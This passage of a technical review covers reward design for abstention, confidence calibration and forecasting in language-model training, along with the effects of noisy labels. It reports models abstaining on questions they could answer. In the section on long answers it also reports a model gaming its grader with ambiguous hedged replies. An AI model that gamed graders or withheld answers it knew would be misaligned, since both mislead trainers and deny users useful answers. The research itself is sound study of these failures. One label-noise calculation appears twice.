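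Abstention can also spread to questions that a model already answers well. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model chose between answering and abstaining with its first token, so the researchers could measure the probability of each. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it was mostly abstaining on questions it could answer.

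When the researchers removed the effect of the rewards on the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had taught the model to abstain on easy ones. The reverse happens under a right-or-wrong reward, where answerable questions make the model abstain less on unanswerable ones. Unlike GRPO, the training method did not divide by the standard deviation, so the problem is not limited to GRPO.

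Trainers might expect the penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent this. Let h be the probability of answering a question, v = ln(h/(1 − h)) its log-odds, and v₀ the log-odds before training. Che and colleagues show that the average change in v is proportional to

h(1 − h) × [q − L(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)]

where q is the chance that an answer is right, L is the cost of an error and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The factor h(1 − h) multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the original model. It is 0.25 when h is one half and about 0.001 when h is 0.1 per cent, so both forces become about 250 times weaker as answers become rare.

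If each question had its own v and the drift penalty were weak, the model would learn the right choice for each question. The collapse occurs because questions share parameters and answering everything loses points on average. The collapse may not be permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates before the median returned to 1. The KARL experiment was very probably too short to show such a recovery, since one pass through its data in batches of 64 takes 300 steps.

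The condition about average losses may also explain why Wei and colleagues saw no collapse with TruthRL. On CRAG with retrieval, the untrained Llama answered 48.8 per cent of questions correctly and 43.5 per cent incorrectly, so answering gained points on average, whereas it lost points on NaturalQuestions in the KARL experiment. But this explanation is incomplete, because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B also lost points by answering CRAG questions without retrieval, yet it still answered a third of them after three-way training.

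### Rewarding abstention only after failure

In KARL, the score for an abstention depends on the whole group of eight replies. If at least one reply is right, right answers score +1, while wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If no reply is right, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1.

This rule still favours abstaining in groups without a right answer, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Such groups then provide no learning signal, so the model can keep looking for answers. The other half use the new rule, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining entirely. In the second stage, every question uses the new rule, and the model learns to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong.

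Both parts of the first stage matter. When every question used the new rule from the start, Llama's share of right answers ended at 36.0 per cent. Using the right-or-wrong reward for every question in the first stage eliminated abstentions, and the second stage could not bring them back because there were none to reinforce.

Group size also had an effect, with right answers falling from 42.7 to 32.2 per cent when each question got four replies instead of eight. If each reply has a 20 per cent chance of being right, all the replies will be wrong 41 per cent of the time in a group of four and 17 per cent of the time in a group of eight. Training with smaller groups therefore rewards abstention more often on questions the model can sometimes answer.

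KARL also gets more right answers partly because its reward favours answering at lower confidence. If the other seven replies all attempt an answer, abstaining earns more on average than answering only when the chance of being right, p, is below (1 − p)⁷, which means below about 20 per cent. Under the ordinary three-way reward, the threshold is 50 per cent. When the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four test sets). For Llama on NaturalQuestions, however, the three-way model scores higher once the penalty exceeds 1.5 points.

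### The same reward can suit one model and silence another

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. They used GRPO to train IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on medical entrance exam questions, each with four options plus "I don't know".

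| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: wrong | Qwen 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10.3% | 41% |

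Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are less prone to abstaining too often when abstaining earns credit. But the two models come from different families and differ in accuracy, and the test had only about 100 questions. Before training, Granite was right on 48 per cent of the questions it answered and Qwen on 71 per cent. The threshold was above Granite's figure in exactly the two runs where abstention came to dominate, and it was never above Qwen's. The difference could therefore be due to accuracy relative to the threshold, which is the condition in Che and colleagues' theory, rather than to size.

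Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar pattern on grade-school mathematics when they varied the penalty for an error. Their model was 70 per cent accurate, so answering every problem would break even at a penalty of about 2.3 points. At 2.9 points the model kept answering, perhaps because it improved during training. At about 9 points, it ended up answering at most 3 per cent of problems in both runs.

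Training can also leave a model abstaining too rarely. On open-ended mathematics, Granite abstained on only 0.03 per cent of problems before training, which gave GRPO almost nothing to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it was right on 66 per cent of problems, wrong on 34 per cent and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it first on data in which a random 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this model was right on 35 per cent, wrong on 26 per cent and abstained on 39 per cent. Its share of right answers was 31 points lower than that of the model without the fine-tuning, while its share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower. Roughly four in five of the withheld answers would have been right, so the model was hedging under any ordinary penalty for errors.

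### Adjusting the credit to the question or the user

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the credit for abstaining by question. It calculates GRPO advantages under the three-way reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. In a group with one right answer, six wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage rises from +0.90 to +1.61. With six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, it falls from −0.90 to −1.61.

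This strengthens the existing push in both directions but leaves the 50 per cent threshold in place. It also pushes harder towards abstaining when every attempt is wrong, so it does not remove the trap. With Llama, TIAR improved a combined measure of missed and unwarranted abstentions on 17 of 31 test sets, and its average accuracy was 72.6 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for the three-way reward. With one training run per method, these small gains are little evidence of any benefit.

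Pan and colleagues contrast TIAR with a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states the acceptable risk. The prompt gives a threshold t, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics, using GRPO and a random threshold for each example. The model ignored the threshold and abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer loses no points.

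*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which hides the size of the penalty when a group has only two different rewards. Most groups had one or two different rewards, so the model got little information about what the stated threshold meant.

They removed the division, but thresholds near 1 produced penalties large enough to dominate training. To limit these penalties, they multiplied all rewards at a given threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the best choice unchanged, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. At t = 0 its accuracy was 57.4 per cent, compared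 with 58.2 per cent after right-or-wrong training, so learning to abstain had reduced its ability only slightly.

The control was imperfect, since accuracy at the 90 per cent threshold was only 81 per cent. On obscure facts from SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold.

### Relabelling unknown questions

R-Tuning can also teach a model to abstain. It is supervised fine-tuning on data that give "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues tried it, using their 256-answer test to find those questions.

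Averaged over four benchmarks without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B trained with R-Tuning gave 11.3 per cent wrong answers and 9.8 per cent right ones. With three-way reinforcement learning, it gave 12.9 per cent wrong and 18.6 per cent right, almost twice as many right answers for a similar number of errors. Llama did worse on both counts with R-Tuning (33.5 per cent wrong and 19.9 per cent right) than with three-way reinforcement learning (20.5 and 31.0 per cent).

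One likely reason is that R-Tuning fixes its labels before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a right answer in the same group of samples can count against an abstention as the model changes. Supervised fine-tuning only makes the labeled reply more likely. Since "I don't know" is the same reply to every unknown question, the model may easily learn to overuse it.

### Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects?

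The KARL experiments can test this because the models were trained only on NaturalQuestions. The table shows Llama's results on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

| Training | BioASQ: right | BioASQ: wrong | BioASQ: abstained | ARC: right | ARC: wrong | ARC: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | 81.7% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
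| R-Tuning | 27.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% | 10.3% | 1.9% | 87.8% |
| Three-way reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 71.9% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 9.1% |

Abstention carried over with every method, but the models sometimes abstained on questions they would have answered correctly. On the science questions, about 82 per cent of the answers that R-Tuning withheld would have been right. The estimate is 55 per cent for the three-way reward, just above its threshold, and 19 per cent for KARL. The reinforcement-learning methods also adapted better to difficulty. On grade-school mathematics, which the untrained Llama mostly got right, the three-way model abstained on only 3 per cent of problems.

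Wu and colleagues tested a larger change of subject by training a model on mathematics to report its confidence, then applying it to the obscure facts in SimpleQA. They withheld any answer with confidence below 50 per cent. The share of questions on which the model gave a right answer or had a wrong one withheld rose from 14 per cent before training to 54 per cent after. But the model still abstained too little on this test, since it knew only about 6 per cent of the answers and would have scored 94 per cent by abstaining on every question.

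### Leaving out detail in long answers

In a long answer, a model can abstain by leaving out a claim, as Kang and colleagues' model did in biographies and plot summaries on unfamiliar topics. Kang and colleagues counted true facts, but such a count can miss lost detail because a vague fact may count as much as a precise one.

That scoring can also encourage hedging. Suppose that a true claim earns +2 and a false one −3, as in that experiment. A model can give someone's exact date of birth, with a 90 per cent chance of being right, or only the year, with a 99 per cent chance. If each answer counts as one claim, the date earns 1.5 points on average and the year 1.95. The model scores higher by withholding a date it probably knows, unless the grader gives extra credit for precision. The KARL researchers acknowledge that their three-outcome reward is poorly suited to long answers.

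A model can also exploit the grader by hedging. When a language model graded replies as right, wrong or abstaining, the KARL researchers saw the trained model produce ambiguous replies that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as abstaining if they did not. They prevented this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the rest of the replies to the grader.

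Wu and colleagues train their model to mark doubtful claims instead of omitting them. Deleting a step from a mathematical solution would break the argument, so the model writes every step and attaches a confidence to each. Training uses only the correctness of the final answer. In one version, the step confidences are multiplied to give the confidence in the whole solution. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give 11 per cent, which may be realistic for the solution, but 80 per cent is too high for a faulty step. Another version uses the lowest step confidence, which encourages the model to single out the weakest step.

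On 100 very hard competition problems, with GPT-5 judging the steps, the version that used the lowest confidence worked better. The chance that a correct step received higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 62 per cent before training to 79 per cent, while the share of correct steps fell slightly, from 56 to 54 per cent. Readers can see where the model is unsure without losing detail. The method may not work as well for biographies, because the facts in a biography depend on one another less than the steps of a proof do.

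## Can a model be trained on chance outcomes and stay calibrated?

Forecasting is the clearest test of whether unavoidable penalties do harm, because even a perfect forecaster loses points to chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a fair die. The right probability for a six is 1/6, but the die either lands on six or it doesn't, so a forecast of 1/6 never earns the maximum reward. If the die lands on six, a forecast of 100 per cent would have scored better.

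### What the Brier score teaches

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Used as a reward, it is −(q − y)². If the event has a true probability p, the average reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The term −(q − p)² is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the best forecast is the true probability. The term −p(1 − p) is the unavoidable penalty, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.139 for the die.

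| Forecast of a six | Loss if the die lands on six | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 16.7% | 0.694 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.833 |

Every forecast loses at least 0.139 on average, and an honest forecast loses exactly that. As with the log loss on an unknown birthday, only the loss above this minimum affects what the model learns.

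Calibration depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y instead of its square, the average loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best forecast would always be 0 or 100 per cent. On the die, a forecast of 0 would lose 0.167, while forecasting the true probability of one in six would lose 0.278. A right-or-wrong reward for naming the outcome has a similar flaw, because the best answer is always "not a six" and the reward does not depend on how sure the model is. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect overconfidence from such training.

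The Brier score also rewards knowledge. Suppose the chance of rain is 10 per cent on half of all days and 50 per cent on the rest. A forecaster who always gives 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated and loses 0.21 a day on average. A forecaster who tells the two kinds of day apart loses only 0.17. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this additional quality sharpness and note that proper scoring rules reward it along with calibration. The unavoidable part of a loss therefore depends on what the forecaster knows.

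### Learning from one outcome at a time

The honest forecast is best on average, but each event happens only once, so the feedback is noisy. Levy tested whether a small Qwen model could learn from such feedback, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy used each answer as the percentage chance of drawing a yes rather than a no. One model earned rewards for matching the percentage, another for matching the yes or no, and a control model only for correct formatting.

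Levy ran the yes-or-no version twice, with different random draws. In one run the model performed more like the one trained on percentages, and in the other more like the control. Two runs are too few to say how often such training works, but the random draw of outcomes clearly affected the result at this scale.

Training on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes can reduce the noise. People in these markets bet on events, and the price implies a probability. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, treat outcomes and prices as two noisy estimates of the same hidden probability. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a single outcome has a root-mean-square error of 46 percentage points as an estimate of that chance, and the average of 100 similar outcomes has an error of 4.6 points. A market price with an error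 of 5 points is therefore as accurate as the average of about 84 outcomes.

Prices are therefore more useful for rare events such as presidential elections, while outcomes are more useful for events with many close parallels. Lee and colleagues also point out that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. Levy trained small models on prices from the 512 most heavily traded questions on the market Polymarket. One with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, which shows that it learned to imitate the market but doesn't show that it predicted events better.

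### Training on real events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and in later runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions. Each prompt included news headlines from before a randomly chosen date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had been resolved.

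Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. Their reward was the log score, the log loss with its sign reversed. They tested the model on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual frequency, across groups of similar forecasts.

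| Training | Test questions | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion model, ReMax, seven forecasts combined | Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| 14-billion model, GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B, log score | Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, log score | Generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

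Calibration improved in every case, although the model could not have known the outcome of any training question. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored barely better than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50 per cent every time. Taking the median of seven of its forecasts made little difference, which suggests that the gains came from training.

Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the 1,265 Polymarket test questions. The unavoidable loss for someone with the traders' information was therefore probably no more than about 0.15, and at least 0.04 of the trained models' loss came from missing information or poor judgement.

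A model that can search may recover some of the missing information. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a forecaster's excess loss into an information gap, caused by evidence it did not find, and a reporting gap, caused by stating the wrong probability given the evidence it had. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search dated news and forecast the same event on several dates. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions that often had more than two outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. They then swapped the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models and found that training had narrowed both gaps.

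In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to forecast events that had not yet happened. Each evening, the models searched the web and forecast up to 500 events due the next day. A day later, the system looked up the outcomes and updated the models using the Brier score. Over eight days of training, the Brier score and calibration error improved for all three models. The system discarded about 36 per cent of the questions because their outcomes were not available in time. The models could find betting odds online, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look them up.

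Outcome training can also make forecasts too extreme. In one of the 2025 runs, 39.3 per cent of forecasts fell below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model described this as very unlikely in its reasoning and gave a probability of 0.000.

Repeating questions during training can cause extreme forecasts. On a second pass, the model may remember the outcome, so the event is no longer a matter of chance for it, and the Brier score correctly favours a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. This teaches the model to memorise outcomes, which doesn't help with new questions. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by showing the model each question only once, so repetition cannot explain the 39.3 per cent in their run with ordinary GRPO. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation,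 only 7.9 per cent of forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

### How dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and GRPO compares just two forecasts, 70 and 80 per cent. The 80 per cent forecast scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
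|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for a forecast of 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier reward for a forecast of 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of the 80% forecast, subtracting the mean only | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of the 80% forecast, also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Subtracting only the mean gives the 80 per cent forecast a negative average advantage, so training correctly makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes its small gain and its large loss the same size, 1. The higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time, so training now makes it more likely. The same would happen with a 90 per cent forecast compared with an 80 per cent one.

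Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derive the effect for larger groups in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ when it doesn't. Ordinary GRPO in effect weights the two cases by p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀, instead of p and 1 − p.

If all the forecasts are close to some value q, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is roughly q/(1 − q) for both the Brier score and the log score. The update then moves the forecasts towards a target probability whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the current odds. If an event has a 70 per cent chance and the forecasts are near 70 per cent, the target odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84 per cent. Once the forecasts reach 84 per cent, the target rises to 93 per cent, and both keep rising towards certainty. For events less likely than not, forecasts move towards zero in the same way.

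Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a minimal model that chose a probability between 1 and 99 per cent for each of 20 categories of question. They drew each category's true probability at random and used the log score as the reward. After training with GRPO, the model forecast 1 per cent for every category with a true probability below one half and 99 per cent for every category with a true probability above one half.

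They also trained Qwen3-4B on the results of a laboratory experiment. The model had to estimate the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic questions | Accuracy, synthetic questions | Calibration error, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
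| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other replies | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Every method used the same scoring rule and outcomes, so neither chance nor the Brier or log score explains this overconfidence. Accuracy hardly changed, because forecasts of 70 and 99 per cent both count as "yes", so a trainer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the problem.

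Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. The division can make these forecasts too extreme or too flat, or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome. In their experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but left accuracy in picking the most likely outcome largely unchanged.

Subtracting only the mean preserves the direction of the average update, but in the Polymarket experiments, the model trained this way sometimes switched to Chinese in the middle of an answer or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text. With these penalties and the larger training set, gibberish became less common and 13.1 per cent of forecasts were in the extreme ranges. Some extreme forecasts are justified because some events are nearly certain.

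### Scoring a model's confidence in its own answers

A model that guesses a stranger's birthday is in much the same position as someone forecasting a die roll. The answer is fixed, but as far as the model can tell, its guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this similarity in a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and the reward is

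c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence is again q = p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

A blind guess at a birthday, with a stated confidence of 0.3 per cent, receives an average reward slightly above zero. RLCR therefore doesn't discourage the guess, but it does encourage the model to state low confidence in it. This doesn't help a user who sees only the date.

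The log score doesn't work in the same formula, even though it is proper. With honest confidence, the average reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, which is more than the model would earn for any answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus for correctness removes this problem entirely, because the log score's penalty has no upper limit. For the Brier score, a bonus of 1 is just enough to remove it.

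*Future-as-Label* could use the log score safely because its questions fixed the event in advance. The model chose only the probability, so it could not replace a hard question with a statement that was sure to be false.

Damani and colleagues confirmed the difference with a lottery that had five possible results and unknown odds. A model saw up to five draws and had to predict the next one. It could also reply "−1", which was always wrong. With the log score, the model learned to reply "−1" with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time and its calibration error was 0.02.

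The collapse does not always happen. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained with the log score kept answering and was 59.5 per cent accurate. But rewarding calibration alone did cause a collapse, even with the Brier score: a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions switched to empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

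### How well RLCR works

For their main test, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so many errors were unavoidable unless the model had already learned the missing facts. They trained separate models on mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other test sets: accuracy | Six other test sets: calibration error | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: calibration error |
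|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 37 per cent. This equalled its share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model whose stated confidence was nearly always above 90 per cent. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. It worked less well on unfamiliar subjects, where the average calibration error was still 21 percentage points.

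The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered more than this analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In a later study, *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated RLCR on mathematics with three models and found larger drops in accuracy for some of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.40 with a right-or-wrong reward to 0.22 with RLCR, and accuracy fell from 56.9 to 54.8 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 0.32 to 0.16, and accuracy fell only from 66.6 to 66.0 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the error fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, and accuracy fell from 59.5 to 52.1 per cent. The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the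 best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach.

Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises this confidence when the answer is wrong, and penalises any gap between it and the model's confidence in its answer when the answer is right. With Llama, this raised accuracy to 56.7 per cent and reduced the calibration error to 0.25. But the combined reward is no longer proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with an even chance of being right scores best by stating 40 per cent confidence in its answer. That may offset overconfidence, but it would train a well-calibrated model to understate its confidence.

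*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a bonus of 4q(1 − q), multiplied by a chosen weight, to keep the confidence q away from 0 and 1. The bonus has a similar side effect. With a weight of one tenth relative to the Brier penalty, a model that is 90 per cent likely to be right scores best by reporting 79 per cent confidence.

RLCR can also fail to change a model's confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B with it on trivia questions. Over 437 training steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93 per cent, while accuracy varied between about 69 and 81 per cent. The researchers had done little tuning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model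 almost never states 60 per cent confidence, training has few chances to reward that answer, even when it would score better.

Another possible reason is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues had removed. When every reply in a group gives the same answer, all are right or all are wrong, and only the confidences differ. The replies then amount to several forecasts of one event, and the division pushes confidence towards the extremes.

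This complicates a comparison by Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to estimate the chance that a given answer was wrong. They scored one version's estimates against the actual results, using the Brier score, and the other's against a target probability. They estimated this target from how much the model's answers to the same question varied, then adjusted it using questions with known answers. On trivia questions, the calibration error was 15.7 per cent with the Brier score and 7.2 per cent with the target. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, it was 33.3 per cent with the Brier score and 3.2 per cent with the target.

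A target probability is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong result, for the same reason a market price is less noisy than a single outcome. But some of the Brier score's poor results may be due to the training method. Jenane and colleagues describe their version of GRPO as using normalised rewards, and each group contained estimates for one fixed answer. If they did divide by the standard deviation, that would have distorted the Brier version but not the target-probability version, because a fixed target gives each estimate only one possible reward.

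## What do wrong labels do to a model's predictions and confidence?

A proper scoring rule teaches a model how often each chance outcome occurs, which is what a forecaster needs to know. If some labels are wrong, the rule also teaches the model how often the people or programs that wrote them make mistakes. The model loses points for a correct answer whenever the label is wrong, and it usually can't tell which labels are wrong.

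Most of the theory concerns classification, in which a model gives a probability to each label in a fixed set. Researchers developed much of it for older image classifiers, but those classifiers used the same log loss as language models.

### Where the errors fall

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, by Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), defines three kinds of label noise. Suppose a company wants to sort its emails into complaints and other messages. If a software fault flips a random 20 per cent of the training labels, the noise is uniform. If labellers miss 30 per cent of the complaints but mark only 5 per cent of the other messages as complaints, the noise is class-dependent. If they mostly mislabel particular messages, such as sarcastic complaints that look like praise, the noise is example-dependent.

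Human labeling errors are often example-dependent. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examined people's labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that annotators tended to make mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. These errors hurt the performance of networks more than the same number of artificial errors did. But most of the mathematical guarantees cover only uniform or class-dependent noise.

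### How 20 per cent noise teaches 80 per cent confidence

Suppose that every email is clearly either a complaint or not, and that someone has flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random. A complaint then has the label "complaint" 80 per cent of the time. If the model gives that label a probability q, its average log loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, but 20% of its training labels are wrong. If a model gives yes a probability of q, its average cross-entropy loss on those labels is −0.8 ln(q) − 0.2 ln(1 − q). This is lowest when q is 0.8, where the loss is 0.50. When q is 0.99, the loss is 0.93. The Brier score also has its minimum at 0.8.

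The model's top choice is still right every time, but its confidence is only 80 per cent. That is the right confidence for predicting the next noisy label, but it is 20 percentage points too low for the email's true category. This hedging comes entirely from penalties that the model could not have avoided by answering correctly.

Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, give the general formula. If there are K labels, a label is wrong with probability ω, and the errors fall evenly on the other labels, then a true probability g becomes

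(1 − ωK/(K − 1)) g + ω/(K − 1)

With two labels and 20 per cent noise, this is 0.2 + 0.6g, so a true probability of 90 per cent becomes 74 per cent. The labels keep the same order as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50 per cent for two labels and 75 per cent for four. With four labels and 60 per cent noise, the right label still gets 40 per cent and each wrong one 20 per cent. Olmin and Lindsten prove that the most probable label also stays the same if ω varies between examples, provided it stays below the limit and the errors are spread evenly. However, the model becomes less certain and is no longer calibrated to the true labels. In a small demonstration with two classes of points, flipping 20 per cent of the training labels reduced accuracy only from 99.2 to 98.4 per cent but made the predictions clearly less certain.

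Labelling errors are more likely to change the model's top choice when they are uneven. Suppose labellers miss 40 per cent of complaints but never label anything else a complaint. A message with a 70 per cent chance of being a complaint is then labelled as one only 42 per cent of the time, so the model learns to choose the other label. Wrong labels can also make the model overconfident. If 90 per cent of labellers mistake a certain kind of sarcasm for praise, the model learns to be 90 per cent confident in the wrong answer.

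### Losses that ignore uniform noise

A trainer can avoid the hedging by choosing a different loss. Write ℓ(q, k) for the loss when the model's probabilities are q and the label is k. Ghosh and colleagues proved for two labels, and later extended to more, that a loss is robust to uniform noise if its values over all the labels sum to a constant, whatever the model predicts:

ℓ(q, 1) + ℓ(q, 2) + … + ℓ(q, K) = C

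Researchers call such losses symmetric. To see why the condition works, take an example whose true label is y. Its average loss under uniform noise is

(1 − ω) ℓ(q, y) + ω/(K − 1) × (C − ℓ(q, y)) = (1 − ωK/(K − 1)) ℓ(q, y) + ωC/(K − 1)

The noise only multiplies the clean loss by a number and adds a constant. The best prediction stays the same if that number is positive, which requires the same limit on ω as before.

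The log loss is not symmetric, because its sum over the possible labels depends on the model's prediction. With two labels, the sum is 1.39 if the model gives each label 50 per cent and 4.6 if it gives one of them 99 per cent. The absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability of the given label, always sums to 1. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped and the model gives the correct label of a clear complaint probability q, the average absolute error is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q. This is lowest when q is 1, so the model learns to be certain despite the noise.

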